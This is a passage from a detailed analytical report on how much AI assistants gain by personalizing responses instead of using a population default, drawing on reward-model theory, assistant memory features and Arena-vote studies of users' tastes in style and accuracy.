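# The Economics of Individual Preferences and Population Defaults in AI Assistants

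## What is a population default, and what would improving on it mean?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests in ordinary language, and ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a huge body of writing. Its maker then trained it further to give answers people like. But people like different answers. Some want two sentences and others want two pages, and some find emoji friendly while others find them childish. A maker can pick one way of answering that suits people well on average, or it can try to learn what each user wants and adjust. Adjusting requires users to reveal their preferences and makers to store and apply them, so it matters how much users benefit.

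An assistant's *population default* is how it behaves when it has no information about the particular user, tuned to preferences pooled across many people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's guidelines for model behaviour, describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Personalization means making the response depend on who is asking. The *personalization gain* is how much better a tailored response serves a user than the best available population default.

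### How pooled judgments become one score

Much of the tuning starts from pairwise comparisons, in which a person, often a paid annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgments supply the "human preferences" that guide training, and that managers or clients often choose which values take priority. The population behind a default is therefore the people who rated the responses, and they may not resemble the people who use the product.

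From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B on prompt x is

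P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a probability closer to certainty. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible (formally, the developer minimizes the average of −log P over all recorded choices). The developer can then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or have the assistant write several responses and serve the one with the top score.

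The function r takes only the prompt and the response as inputs, so a *pooled reward model* gives a response the same score for every user. Lee and colleagues give an example in which user A prefers a formal response to a casual one and user B prefers the reverse. The fitted scores come out about equal, so the model doesn't help in choosing a response for either user.

Suppose some people prefer formal answers, others prefer casual ones, and each person picks their favourite style 88% of the time, which is what a gap of 2 in that person's own scores implies. If the two types are equally common, each style wins half the votes and the pooled gap is zero. If 60 people prefer formal answers and 40 prefer casual ones, the formal response wins about 58% of the votes, the pooled gap is about 0.3, and an assistant trained on that score writes formally to everybody. Nobody in this group has a mild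 liking for formality, but a hundred people who all leaned slightly toward it would produce the same votes and the same score. Pooled scores alone can't distinguish the two groups, even though tailoring the style would not help the second.

Public model rankings have the same weakness when they reduce votes to one quality score per model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes instead that the top of a ranking should include any model that a sufficiently large group of users collectively prefers to the models already there.

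A default is a pooled preference that the provider has edited. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to a series of prompts, and the company compared their rankings with those its written rules implied. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and rejected other changes for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company also wrote that a single set of behaviours will probably never suit everyone.

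### Ways to depart from the default

The simplest way to change the default is to ask. "Explain this in two sentences" works immediately and requires no stored data, but the user has to type it again in later chats. With standing instructions, the user writes down once what the assistant should take into account, and the product applies the text to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. ChatGPT also has menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the options More, Default and Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. All of these are forms of *steering*, which means using the model's instructions to tell it what the user likes, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

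*Memory*, information from earlier conversations that the assistant stores and uses in later ones, takes over some of the user's work. ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, mostly kept what users explicitly asked it to keep. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what may be useful. A much-revised version followed on June 4, 2026, as *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that day. OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a system that updates its entries as time passes, so that a trip planned for July is later recorded as taken, and that gives users a summary they can correct. OpenAI evaluates the system on whether replies use remembered facts correctly, follow preferences and stay current. These tests show that the memory works as designed, but they don't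 measure how much more users like the replies.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default on all personal plans and saves separate topics during a chat, which users can read, edit or delete. Memory was a paid feature until Anthropic opened it to free users in March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). It excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, which protects privacy but makes memory somewhat less useful. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account in meal plans only after the user has turned the setting on.

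An assistant can also consult a *profile*, a description of the user that the user supplies or the system infers. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced a Gemini feature that draws on records people made for other purposes in Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. In Woodward's example, Gemini used a family's past trips and interests to suggest an overnight train journey for spring break. Google leaves the connections off until the user turns them on. Memory and profiles overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for ChatGPT's memory. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared the makers' help pages in September 2026 and found some form of memory in the free versions of five assistants, including smaller rivals such as Grok and Perplexity.

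According to the companies, these features give extra text to a model that is otherwise the same for everyone. *Routing* means choosing which model answers a request, or which of several generated responses the user receives. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) describes a platform whose user wants a brief answer. The platform could send the request to a model that tends to be brief, steer its usual model toward brevity, or do both. Training on one person's judgments departs furthest from the default. This can be done, for instance, by fitting a *personalized reward model*, whose score for a response depends on which user will read it.

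### The prompt and the person

In Fradkin and colleagues' example, a user who usually likes detailed explanations asks for a short one today. Any good default gives the short answer, because the prompt asks for it and the request would mean the same from anyone. The usual preference for detail is specific to the user, so an assistant can learn it only from past choices or by being told. It matters when the prompt doesn't specify a length. A practical test is whether the best response would be the same for two people who typed the same prompt. If so, adapting to the prompt is enough.

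Product designers have to decide whether a user's stored preference or their current request takes precedence. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality such as Friendly, but OpenAI explains that a user with that setting who asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs still gets plain, functional code, because the request determines the style.

An assistant's memory can hold a user's circumstances as well as their tastes. A vegetarian and a meat-eater who both ask for dinner ideas need different lists, even if they agree completely about what makes a list good. *Taste heterogeneity* refers to lasting differences in what people value in a response, such as length, tables or a hedged tone. Fradkin and colleagues estimate taste heterogeneity from votes on Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous responses from two models. Their estimates therefore leave out most of what memory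 does for the vegetarian, who might gain a lot from it even with average tastes in prose.

### What to count as better

Research on reward models mostly reports prediction accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response the person chose, measured on comparisons held back from training. In the invented group of 60 and 40, the pooled model is right 58% of the time, and a perfect model of each person is right only 88% of the time because people are inconsistent. Accuracy counts a near-tie and a strong preference equally. A model can also predict a user's choices between two mediocre responses very well even if the assistant can't write a good one.

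A *win rate* is closer to what users experience. It is the share of comparisons in which a user prefers one policy's response to another's, and 50% means no difference. It depends heavily on which policy is used for comparison, and it doesn't show by how much a response won. Side-by-side judgments can also miss trade-offs. OpenAI conceded in its work on collective alignment that participants had judged differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

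The strength of a preference appears in *logits*, the unit of utility in a choice model. The gap of 2 in the example above is a gap of 2 logits. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference of d logits into a choice probability of 1/(1 + e^−d), which gives:

| Difference in logits | Probability of choosing the better response |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

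The conversion from logits to win probability holds for one user and one pair of responses, but not for averages. Fradkin and colleagues report one policy with a mean gain of 0.25 logits and a win rate of 54%, and another with a mean gain of 0.81 logits and a win rate of 65%. The formula would give 56% and 69%. The first policy gives the same response as its opponent on 61% of prompts, each counted as half a win, and wins 59% of the time on the other 39%, which averages to 54%. Win probability also rises more slowly as the gap grows (from 88% at 2 logits to only 98% at 4), so a very large gain for a few users raises the mean in logits much more than the win rate. Reporting both numbers is therefore more informative than reporting either alone.

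Logits measure preference relative to the randomness in people's choices, so if voters in one study click more carelessly than voters in another, the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in logits. Arena votes also provide no way to convert logits into dollars, because users pay nothing. Fradkin and colleagues note that estimates of willingness to pay would let a platform compare the gains directly with the cost of running the models. But willingness to pay reflects income as well as benefit, and it is hard to observe when most people use a free version.

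Satisfaction ratings cover the whole experience, including whether the answer turned out to be useful. But a user who rates a tailored reply 4 out of 5 never sees the default reply and might have given it a 4 too, so only a comparison group can show whether tailoring raised the rating.

Engagement, such as time spent or messages sent, is easy to collect but is the most ambiguous of these measures. A user may send six messages because the conversation is going well or because the first five answers missed the point. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", acknowledging that time on site doesn't always benefit users. Fradkin and colleagues expect that ad-funded platforms will still weigh the cost of better answers against engagement and ad revenue.

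### Comparing with the best default

Under any measure, the improvement depends on the default used as the starting point. If an assistant knows its users perfectly, the gain from personalization is the average value of each user's best response minus the average value of the single response that is best across all users. This gain is never negative, but it can be if the assistant is mistaken about its users.

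In the group of 60 and 40, the best default is formal. Tailoring changes nothing for 60 people and gives the other 40 an improvement of 2 logits, for a mean gain of 0.8 logits and a win rate of 65%. If a researcher used the casual style as the baseline instead, the same tailored assistant would show a gain of 1.2 logits and a win rate of 73%. The extra 0.4 logits come entirely from the worse baseline, and the provider could get them by switching everyone to the formal style, without knowing anything about individual users. A personalization gain is therefore the gain over the best default, and measuring against a weaker default overstates it.

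Fradkin and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as their baseline. It has the highest average utility of the ten models they compare, and they say a platform would choose it if it did not personalize. Their results also include a stricter baseline, a policy that picks among the ten models' responses using the prompt and average tastes. This policy uses no information about the user, so it is also a population default, and it gains 0.25 logits over Gemini. A policy that also uses the user's tastes gains 0.81 logits over Gemini, so knowing the user adds 0.56 logits. When the two policies are directly compared, the user-aware one wins 62% of the time.

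OpenAI's demonstration of its new memory is much looser. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long generic checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names a specific flash trigger for the user's camera. The second answer is obviously better, but a good default would have asked which camera the user owns, and compared with that default, memory saves the user one short reply.

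## How much do people disagree about what makes a good answer?

How much people's tastes differ limits how much personalization can help, since knowing the user adds nothing if everyone wants the same answer to the same prompt. These differences are hard to measure because people's votes also differ when they ask different questions, are in a hurry, or click carelessly. Remembering a user's preferences helps only when they differ from other people's in ways that last.

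### What 128,000 votes imply about taste

The most detailed estimates come from Fradkin and colleagues, who used Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and see responses from two models picked at random. They can vote for one response, declare a tie, or reject both as bad. The researchers kept only complete records in English, which left 128,317 votes on 105 models.

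The researchers recorded thirteen style features of each response: length, ordered lists, unordered lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, and two kinds of hedging. A language model, GLM 5.2, graded each response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then fitted a random-coefficients choice model, a standard tool for studying consumer demand, in which people can value the same feature differently. Roughly,

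utility = (style weights × style features) − (accuracy weight × loss from errors) + (value of the model itself)

where the last term covers whatever users like about a model that the other terms miss. Each style weight is the sum of a population average, a shift that depends on the kind of prompt, and a personal deviation. The personal deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the researchers estimate how wide that curve is for each feature.

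The "both bad" option helps the model estimate how widely preferences vary without knowing which votes came from the same person. Suppose half of all voters like links by 1.5 logits and the other half dislike them by as much. When only one response has a link, it wins roughly half the time, just as it would if all voters were indifferent to links. But when both responses have links, the people who dislike links often reject the pair. If 15% of voters would reject a pair without links, about 25% would reject the pair with them, compared with 15% if all voters were indifferent. The model fits many patterns of this kind at once.

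The table gives the estimates, in logits, for four features, holding everything else about the two responses equal. The last two columns are calculated from the first two using the assumed bell curve.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Users who prefer the response without it | Chance of picking it, for a user one standard deviation below / above average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
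| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 29% / 75% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 35% / 72% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% | 17% / 81% |
| Length (one standard deviation longer) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 52% / 67% |

People largely agree about length, at least when the extra length doesn't reduce accuracy, but they split over emoji, tables and links. The 46% who dislike emoji is the share of the bell curve below zero, not a count of people. It will be near half whenever the average is near zero, even if hardly anyone feels strongly. The last column is more informative because it shows how much the taste would change a person's choices. Emoji appear in only 11% of the responses, tables in 6% and links in 4%, so even a strong taste for links affects few comparisons.

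Accuracy has the largest effect on choices, mostly at the bottom of the scale. A user with average tastes picks a response graded 7 for accuracy over one graded 3 in 73% of cases, but picks a perfect 10 over a 7 in only 57%. That is slightly less often than the same user picks a response that is one standard deviation longer (60%). Users also differ in how much weight they give accuracy. The main estimate is that 16% give it none, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight.

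The 16% depends on the model's assumption that no user prefers errors. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the model fitted about as well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version with three types of user predicted held-out votes better than either, and it gave 35% of users an accuracy weight near zero and 17% a weight more than five times the average. Giving every user the same weight made the predictions worse, so the evidence that users differ is stronger than the evidence for any of these percentages.

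A voter with a zero weight may still care about the truth. The voter may have missed the error, or the grader may have been wrong. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model regrade a sample, it moved more than half of the middling responses into a higher or lower band. People do say that factuality matters to them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with answers across the whole scale.

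### How reliable is one person's ranking?

Another approach is to follow individual voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an earlier Arena release. It ranked 20 models for each person from that person's votes alone, then compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

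The correlation averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that moves points from loser to winner after every contest. With Bradley-Terry scores, it averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of the users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

That conclusion needs a benchmark: what would the correlation be if all 115 people had identical tastes? The users submitted 59 queries on average. Each vote involves two models, so with 20 models each one appears about six times per user. A share of wins out of six is a very rough measurement, with a standard error of about √(0.25/6) ≈ 0.2 for an evenly matched model. Now assume that the models' true win shares have a standard deviation of 0.1. If everyone had the same tastes, the expected correlation between one person's measured win shares and the true ones would be

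0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45

which is almost exactly the Elo result. Identical tastes could have produced it.

The standard deviation of 0.1 in model quality is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. If it were 0.15, identical tastes would give 0.6. The observed 0.43 would then imply a correlation of about 0.7 between a person's true ranking and the crowd's, so people would still disagree, but much less than the raw 0.43 suggests. The calculation also uses plain win shares instead of Elo ratings and ignores the luck of which opponents a model drew.

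For the same reason, the wide range of individual correlations, from −0.32 to 0.90, is weak evidence that tastes vary. Some people voted 25 times and others up to 380. Under the 0.1 assumption, even if everyone had the same tastes, the expected correlation would be 0.30 for someone with 25 votes and 0.78 for someone with 380, before chance variation.

Both methods used the same votes by the same people, so taste can't explain why the Bradley-Terry correlation is only 0.04 and the Elo correlation is ten times as high. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings toward the aggregate. But each person's ratings started from the same value for every model and moved only with that person's votes, so this smoothing pulls models toward one another, not toward the crowd's order. A more likely cause is that Bradley-Terry estimates become unstable when votes are few. A model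 that won or lost every contest has no finite score, so its place at the top or bottom of the list depends on details of the software. A user with 25 votes sees each model two or three times, and about a third of the models would win or lose every time by chance. This may not explain the whole drop, but the Elo result shows that the votes do contain information about the crowd's order, which the Bradley-Terry rankings somehow lost.

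In the paper, a neural network given a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than guessing the average ratings (12% less for Bradley-Terry). Noise alone would not explain this, because noise can't be predicted. However, the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers chose the network's design by its performance on those same 18, which tends to flatter the result. The network could also predict rankings from topics without detecting any difference in taste. A historian and a programmer who want the same qualities in an answer could still rank the models differently, because some models are better at history and others at code.

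A simpler test would be to split each person's votes at random into two halves and rank the models separately from each half. If a person's two rankings match each other no better than they match the crowd's ranking, the votes provide no evidence of personal taste.

### Taste, circumstances and noise

The same person can also want different things on different days. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that preferences change with the task, the user's expertise, time pressure and mood. The paper presents this as an objection to pooled reward models, but it applies equally to a stored profile, which may describe what someone wanted last month.

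So the weight that a person gives to, say, emoji in a particular vote has four parts:

weight = population average + shift due to the prompt + lasting taste + passing deviation

and the vote itself adds noise on top. A good default can use the prompt, and memory can use lasting taste. Passing deviations that leave no trace in the prompt are out of reach for both, unless the assistant asks.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate how the prompt affects voters' preferences, but only as far as three numerical scores capture the differences between prompts. The prompt matters a good deal for some features. A one-standard-deviation shift in one score raises the win rate of a longer response from 60% to 66%. On prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, the penalty for errors is 42% smaller than on the average prompt. Preferences for tables, however, depend much more on the voter than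 on the prompt.

The estimates cannot separate lasting taste from passing deviations. The method treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so someone who likes emoji on Monday and dislikes them on Tuesday looks the same as two people with steady, opposite tastes. Because the variances of independent sources add, the estimated standard deviation of 0.99 for emoji would correspond to 0.70 for lasting taste if half of the variance were passing, and to zero if all of it were. The researchers acknowledge this, and their simulations of personalization assume that all of the variation lasts. Arena links some votes to the same voter, but mostly within one sitting, when the person is probably still working on the same thing in the same mood.

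Repeated votes from the same people over weeks or months would show how much of the spread reflects lasting taste. A study could show each person two pairs of responses a month apart, where the responses in each pair differ only in whether they contain emoji. Two strangers would make the same choice (emoji both times, or no emoji both times) about 50% of the time. Using the estimates above, one person's two choices would match about 59% of the time if the whole spread reflected lasting taste, and 54% if half of it did. These percentages are close because people choose so inconsistently. In the choice model, the random part of a choice between two responses has a standard deviation of 1.8 logits, nearly twice that of the taste for emoji. Telling 59% from 54% would take several hundred people, which is feasible for a company with millions of users.

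The estimates could also be too low. The thirteen features don't measure humour, warmth beyond a positive tone, or political slant, so any lasting tastes for those qualities are counted as noise or as part of the value of the model. Voters also can reveal a taste for a quality only if the responses they are comparing differ in it.

### Differences between countries and within them

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave people responses chosen to differ. The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short responses to each. One was the ordinary output of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three so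 that, for most prompts, two leaned toward opposite values and one was balanced. The opposing values were traditional and secular in some sets, and security and self-expression in others. Everyone who got a prompt chose among the same four responses, translated where needed, so differences in their choices could not come from different questions or from chance variation in a model's output.

The countries were very similar on both contrasts, but individuals within every country varied widely. The same two contrasts explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll on subjects such as religion, family and national pride, but they did not do so here. The researchers suspect that everyday requests, such as those for travel tips or a wedding toast, don't bring out those differences between countries.

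An unknown part of that scatter is noise rather than differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which was 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. The typical American's score on each contrast therefore rests on about three choices, and the typical Indian's on four or five. If everyone chose at random among the three remaining responses, scores based on three choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would cluster around the balanced middle. The published scores also form a wide cloud centred on "balanced". The similarity between countries is much more reliable, because errors of this kind largely cancel out across 3,000 people.

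Americans chose the ordinary response 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The three alternatives included one from each side of the values in question. For everyday requests, a single default can suit most people fairly well, even in a country where people disagree about a great deal.

Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate up to four responses from a pool of 21 models. Model rankings varied by region. One small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different orders among the top ten models, so a regional shift of a few places may be due to chance. Rankings also varied by subject.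 Claude 2 did better when people could ask about anything than when they had to raise something controversial, and the reverse was true of Zephyr, an open model. Which model ranks highest in a region may therefore depend partly on what people there chose to talk about.

In the American sample, no model was the top choice among the four on offer more than 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model can satisfy everybody. That may well be true, but people with identical tastes could produce the same figure if their choices were somewhat inconsistent. For example, a model with an advantage of 0.9 logits over each of three equal rivals would be chosen about 45% of the time.

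Comparing people who asked the same thing is more direct. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?", and their preferences still differed. But fourteen people is a small sample, and they may not have rated the same models. The study also provides little evidence about the style preferences in the Arena estimates, because its models were told to keep responses to 50 words or fewer.

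The data that Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey are better suited to this question. They include more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, with a median of 67 each, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers also made the candidate responses more varied by asking a model to write four that represent diverse values. Of these sets, 60% included a response that leans traditional, compared with only about 15% when the model wrote the four responses independently. Because many people judged each prompt and each person judged many prompts, researchers can check whether someone who departs from the majority on one prompt departs in the same direction on others. Neither the Arena estimates nor the survey scores allow this check.

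## How much would an assistant gain if it knew each user's tastes?

Fradkin and colleagues used their choice model to predict how much an assistant would gain if the tastes estimated from Arena votes lasted and the assistant knew each user's tastes exactly. A real provider would gain less because it would have to estimate tastes from limited evidence.

### The calculation

For each request, a platform has a set of options. An option is a model plus an instruction, possibly empty, that the platform adds to the user's prompt. The platform also has some information, such as the prompt, the user's tastes or the finished responses. The gain is

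gain = E[ max over options of E(utility | information) ] − max over models of E(utility without instructions)

where E means an average. To get the first term, take one request, work out the expected utility of every option given the information, keep the highest, and average these maxima over all users and prompts. The second term is the average utility of the best single model when everybody gets it for everything. A platform with no information and no instructions can only pick that model, so its gain is zero. Correct information never lowers the gain, because the platform can ignore it.

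Fradkin and colleagues collected responses to 4,916 Arena prompts from ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. They then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes and calculated each user's utility for every response. No real person voted on these comparisons, so every gain below is a prediction.

The table compares each policy with always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fixed model. A *prompt router* picks what a user with average tastes would like most, while a *personalized router* picks what the particular user would like most.

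| Policy | Responses generated per request | Mean gain (logits) | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt router, ten models | 10 | 0.25 | 54% |
| Personalized router, ten models | 10 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Prompt router, ten Gemini responses | 10 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Personalized router, ten Gemini responses | 10 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Model chosen in advance from the prompt | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Model chosen in advance from the user's tastes | 1 | 0.24 | 55% |
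| Model chosen in advance from both | 1 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Gemini steered for the user | 1 | 1.0 | 68% |
| Model chosen in advance from the user's tastes, then steered | 1 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Personalized router, six models' steered and unsteered responses | 12 | 1.6 | 77% |

The last three rows use a slightly different sample (100 simulated users and 100 of the prompts). On this sample, the ten-model personalized router gains 0.77 logits instead of 0.81.

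### How much of the gain comes from knowing the user?

Fradkin and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from knowing the user, which adds 0.56 logits to the prompt router's gain and accounts for 69% of the total.

That share depends on the order in which the platform gets its information. In the sample where the researchers calculated all three figures, the platform gains 0.24 logits if it knows only the user's tastes and picks one model per user, 0.24 if it has only the prompt and the finished responses, and 0.80 if it has everything. Tastes therefore account for 30% of the total when they come first. The remaining 0.32 logits require both kinds of information. For example, to give a user who likes tables the best response with a table, the platform must know about that taste and see which responses contain tables. The 69% figure for tastes includes all of this joint gain, and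 the 30% figure includes none of it. Splitting it evenly would bring the share for tastes to half of the total.

For a provider that already compares ten responses per request, the relevant estimate of the gain from knowing each user's tastes is 0.56 logits. This may be somewhat too high, because the choice model summarizes each prompt in three scores. Anything else the prompt reveals about the answer the user wants would improve the default, leaving less to gain from knowing the user's tastes.

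The simulated users often prefer different models. The personalized router sends 29% of requests to Gemini, 16% to Grok 4, and the remaining 55% to eight other models. The models it picks average 63 points on a benchmark index where Gemini scores 70, so users often do better with a model that is weaker on benchmarks. If each user had to stay with one model, Gemini would be the best choice for only 47% of users.

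Some of this disagreement is hard to interpret. Besides tastes for style, the choice model includes tastes for whether a model reasons at length before answering and for how much text it can take in at once. Voters on Arena judged anonymous responses and couldn't see either attribute, so these tastes must stand in for unknown qualities of the responses that the thirteen style features miss. The model-attribute tastes matter more than the style tastes for the choice of a single model. With style tastes alone, 27% of users would have a different best model from the average user, compared with 47% for model-attribute tastes alone.

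### What does a 65% win rate mean?

The win rate is 65%, not the 69% that a uniform gain of 0.81 logits would produce, because the gain varies from request to request. On 29% of requests the personalized router serves Gemini's response anyway, and on the other 71% it gains 1.1 logits on average and wins 71% of the time:

0.29 × 50% + 0.71 × 71% ≈ 65%

Even the 71% win rate is below the 75% that a uniform gain of 1.1 logits would give, because very large gains on some requests raise the mean gain more than they raise the win rate.

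Out of 100 requests, the user gets the same response either way in 29, prefers the tailored response in about 50, and prefers Gemini's in about 21. The tailored policy's 35% loss rate counts half of the 29 identical pairs as losses. When the default is the prompt router, which is a better default than Gemini, the two responses are identical in 36 requests, and the user prefers the tailored response in about 44 and the router's in about 20.

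The router has each user's exact tastes and never picks a response with a lower predicted utility than Gemini's, so those lost comparisons come from the random part of the choice model. That part covers both careless clicks and qualities that the researchers didn't measure. If careless clicks explain most of the losses, tailoring rarely hurts anyone, but if unmeasured qualities do, some users would be better off with the default.

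People choose inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks one side of a pair with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80%. An assistant that always gave the response the person tends to prefer would therefore win only about 80% of such comparisons. A 65% win rate is halfway between no improvement (50%) and that ceiling. The ceiling is a rough estimate because the sample was tiny and the researchers had selected pairs that differed a lot.

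### Fit and luck

A model writes a different response each time it answers a prompt, so a router choosing among ten responses may gain because one model suits the user or because one response happened to turn out well. The second effect can be large. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Picking the best version for each problem seemed to add 0.113 to their measure of performance, but sampling noise could account for 0.096 of that.

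To test whether the gains came from chance differences between responses, Fradkin and colleagues replaced the ten models with ten responses from Gemini. The personalized router still gained 0.55 logits, about two thirds of its gain from ten models. The prompt router gained 0.32 logits, slightly more than from ten models. A variety of models therefore helps only when the platform knows the user's tastes. The pick from ten models beats the pick from ten Gemini responses 55% of the time when the user's tastes are known, but only 48% of the time when the router uses average tastes. Part of the 55% could arise because ten different models produce more varied responses, even if none of them consistently suits a particular user.

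The Gemini result also means that personalization should be compared with a stronger default. A platform that can generate ten responses but knows nothing about its users should get all ten from Gemini, for a gain of 0.32 logits. The ten-model personalized router adds about 0.49 logits over that default, instead of 0.56. A platform that has only Gemini would gain about 0.23 logits from learning its users' tastes.

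A response that is good by luck still benefits the user who receives it, but some of the measured gain may come from grading errors. The same automated accuracy grade helps select the response and measure the gain. If the grader mistakenly gives a wrong answer a 10, a router is more likely to serve that answer, and the calculation counts the mistake as an improvement. Having more responses to choose from creates more chances for this to happen.

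### Choosing a model before it answers

Generating ten responses and discarding nine is expensive and slow. A platform that must instead choose a model before generating a response loses most of the gain. Knowing the prompt and the user's exact tastes, it gains 0.33 logits, compared with 0.80 for the personalized router on the same prompts.

Randomness explains part of the drop, because nobody can know before a model answers whether that answer will be one of its better ones. The researchers had nine models answer each of 497 prompts five times. For a user with average tastes, a model's advantage on a particular prompt had a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, while its repeated answers to the same prompt varied by 0.56 logits.

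Poor forecasts explain the rest. A rule that used the average of four earlier answers by each model to the same prompt captured 65% of the personalized router's gain, while the researchers' forecasts captured 41%. Better forecasts could help considerably, but a platform can capture about 35% of the gain only by looking at the finished response.

These results are compatible with the ten-response test, even though the shares add up to more than 100%. Repeated draws from one model gave about 68% of the gain, and lasting differences between models gave 65%. The gain from picking the best of ten responses depends on their total standard deviation, which is less than the sum of the standard deviations from each independent source. With two equally large sources of variation, either one alone would give about 1/√2, or 71%, of the combined gain.

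The table's prompt-only win rate of 50% is probably too low. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a router on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict from the prompt alone which model would win. They then entered the router on Arena as if it were a single model, and visitors voted on its responses. Their best version scored 25 points above the strongest model it could choose. A 400-point lead on Arena's scale means odds of ten to one, so 25 points is a win rate of about 54%, or 0.14 logits. This somewhat overstates the gain, because it is the result for the best of four versions and the researchers attribute part of its lead to chance, but all four beat the strongest model.

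Fradkin and colleagues may have found almost no gain because they fitted their forecasts on responses to only about 4,000 prompts. If a good router can gain 0.14 logits from the prompt alone, less of the 0.33-logit gain is due to personalization.

Choosing a model from the prompt alone brings modest gains, even with more data. Arena now runs its own router, Max, trained on more than five million votes, and one version reached first place on the site's overall leaderboard. On prompts with images, Arena reports that Max leads the best single model by only 3 points, a win rate barely above 50%, although Arena had also tuned it for speed. Gains are also limited for routers that aim for correct answers. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that several recent routers, including commercial products, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), 21 methods levelled off at similar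 accuracy, far below that of a router that always picks a model with the right answer. The researchers suggest letting a model begin its answer before deciding whether to use it.

### Telling one model what the user likes

A single model can be steered toward each user's tastes. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest style preferences into at most four plain instructions. One user's instructions were to keep answers short, leave out links and emoji, and word claims cautiously. Gemini then answered 100 prompts for each user, and the choice model scored the responses, so the test used real responses but predicted preferences.

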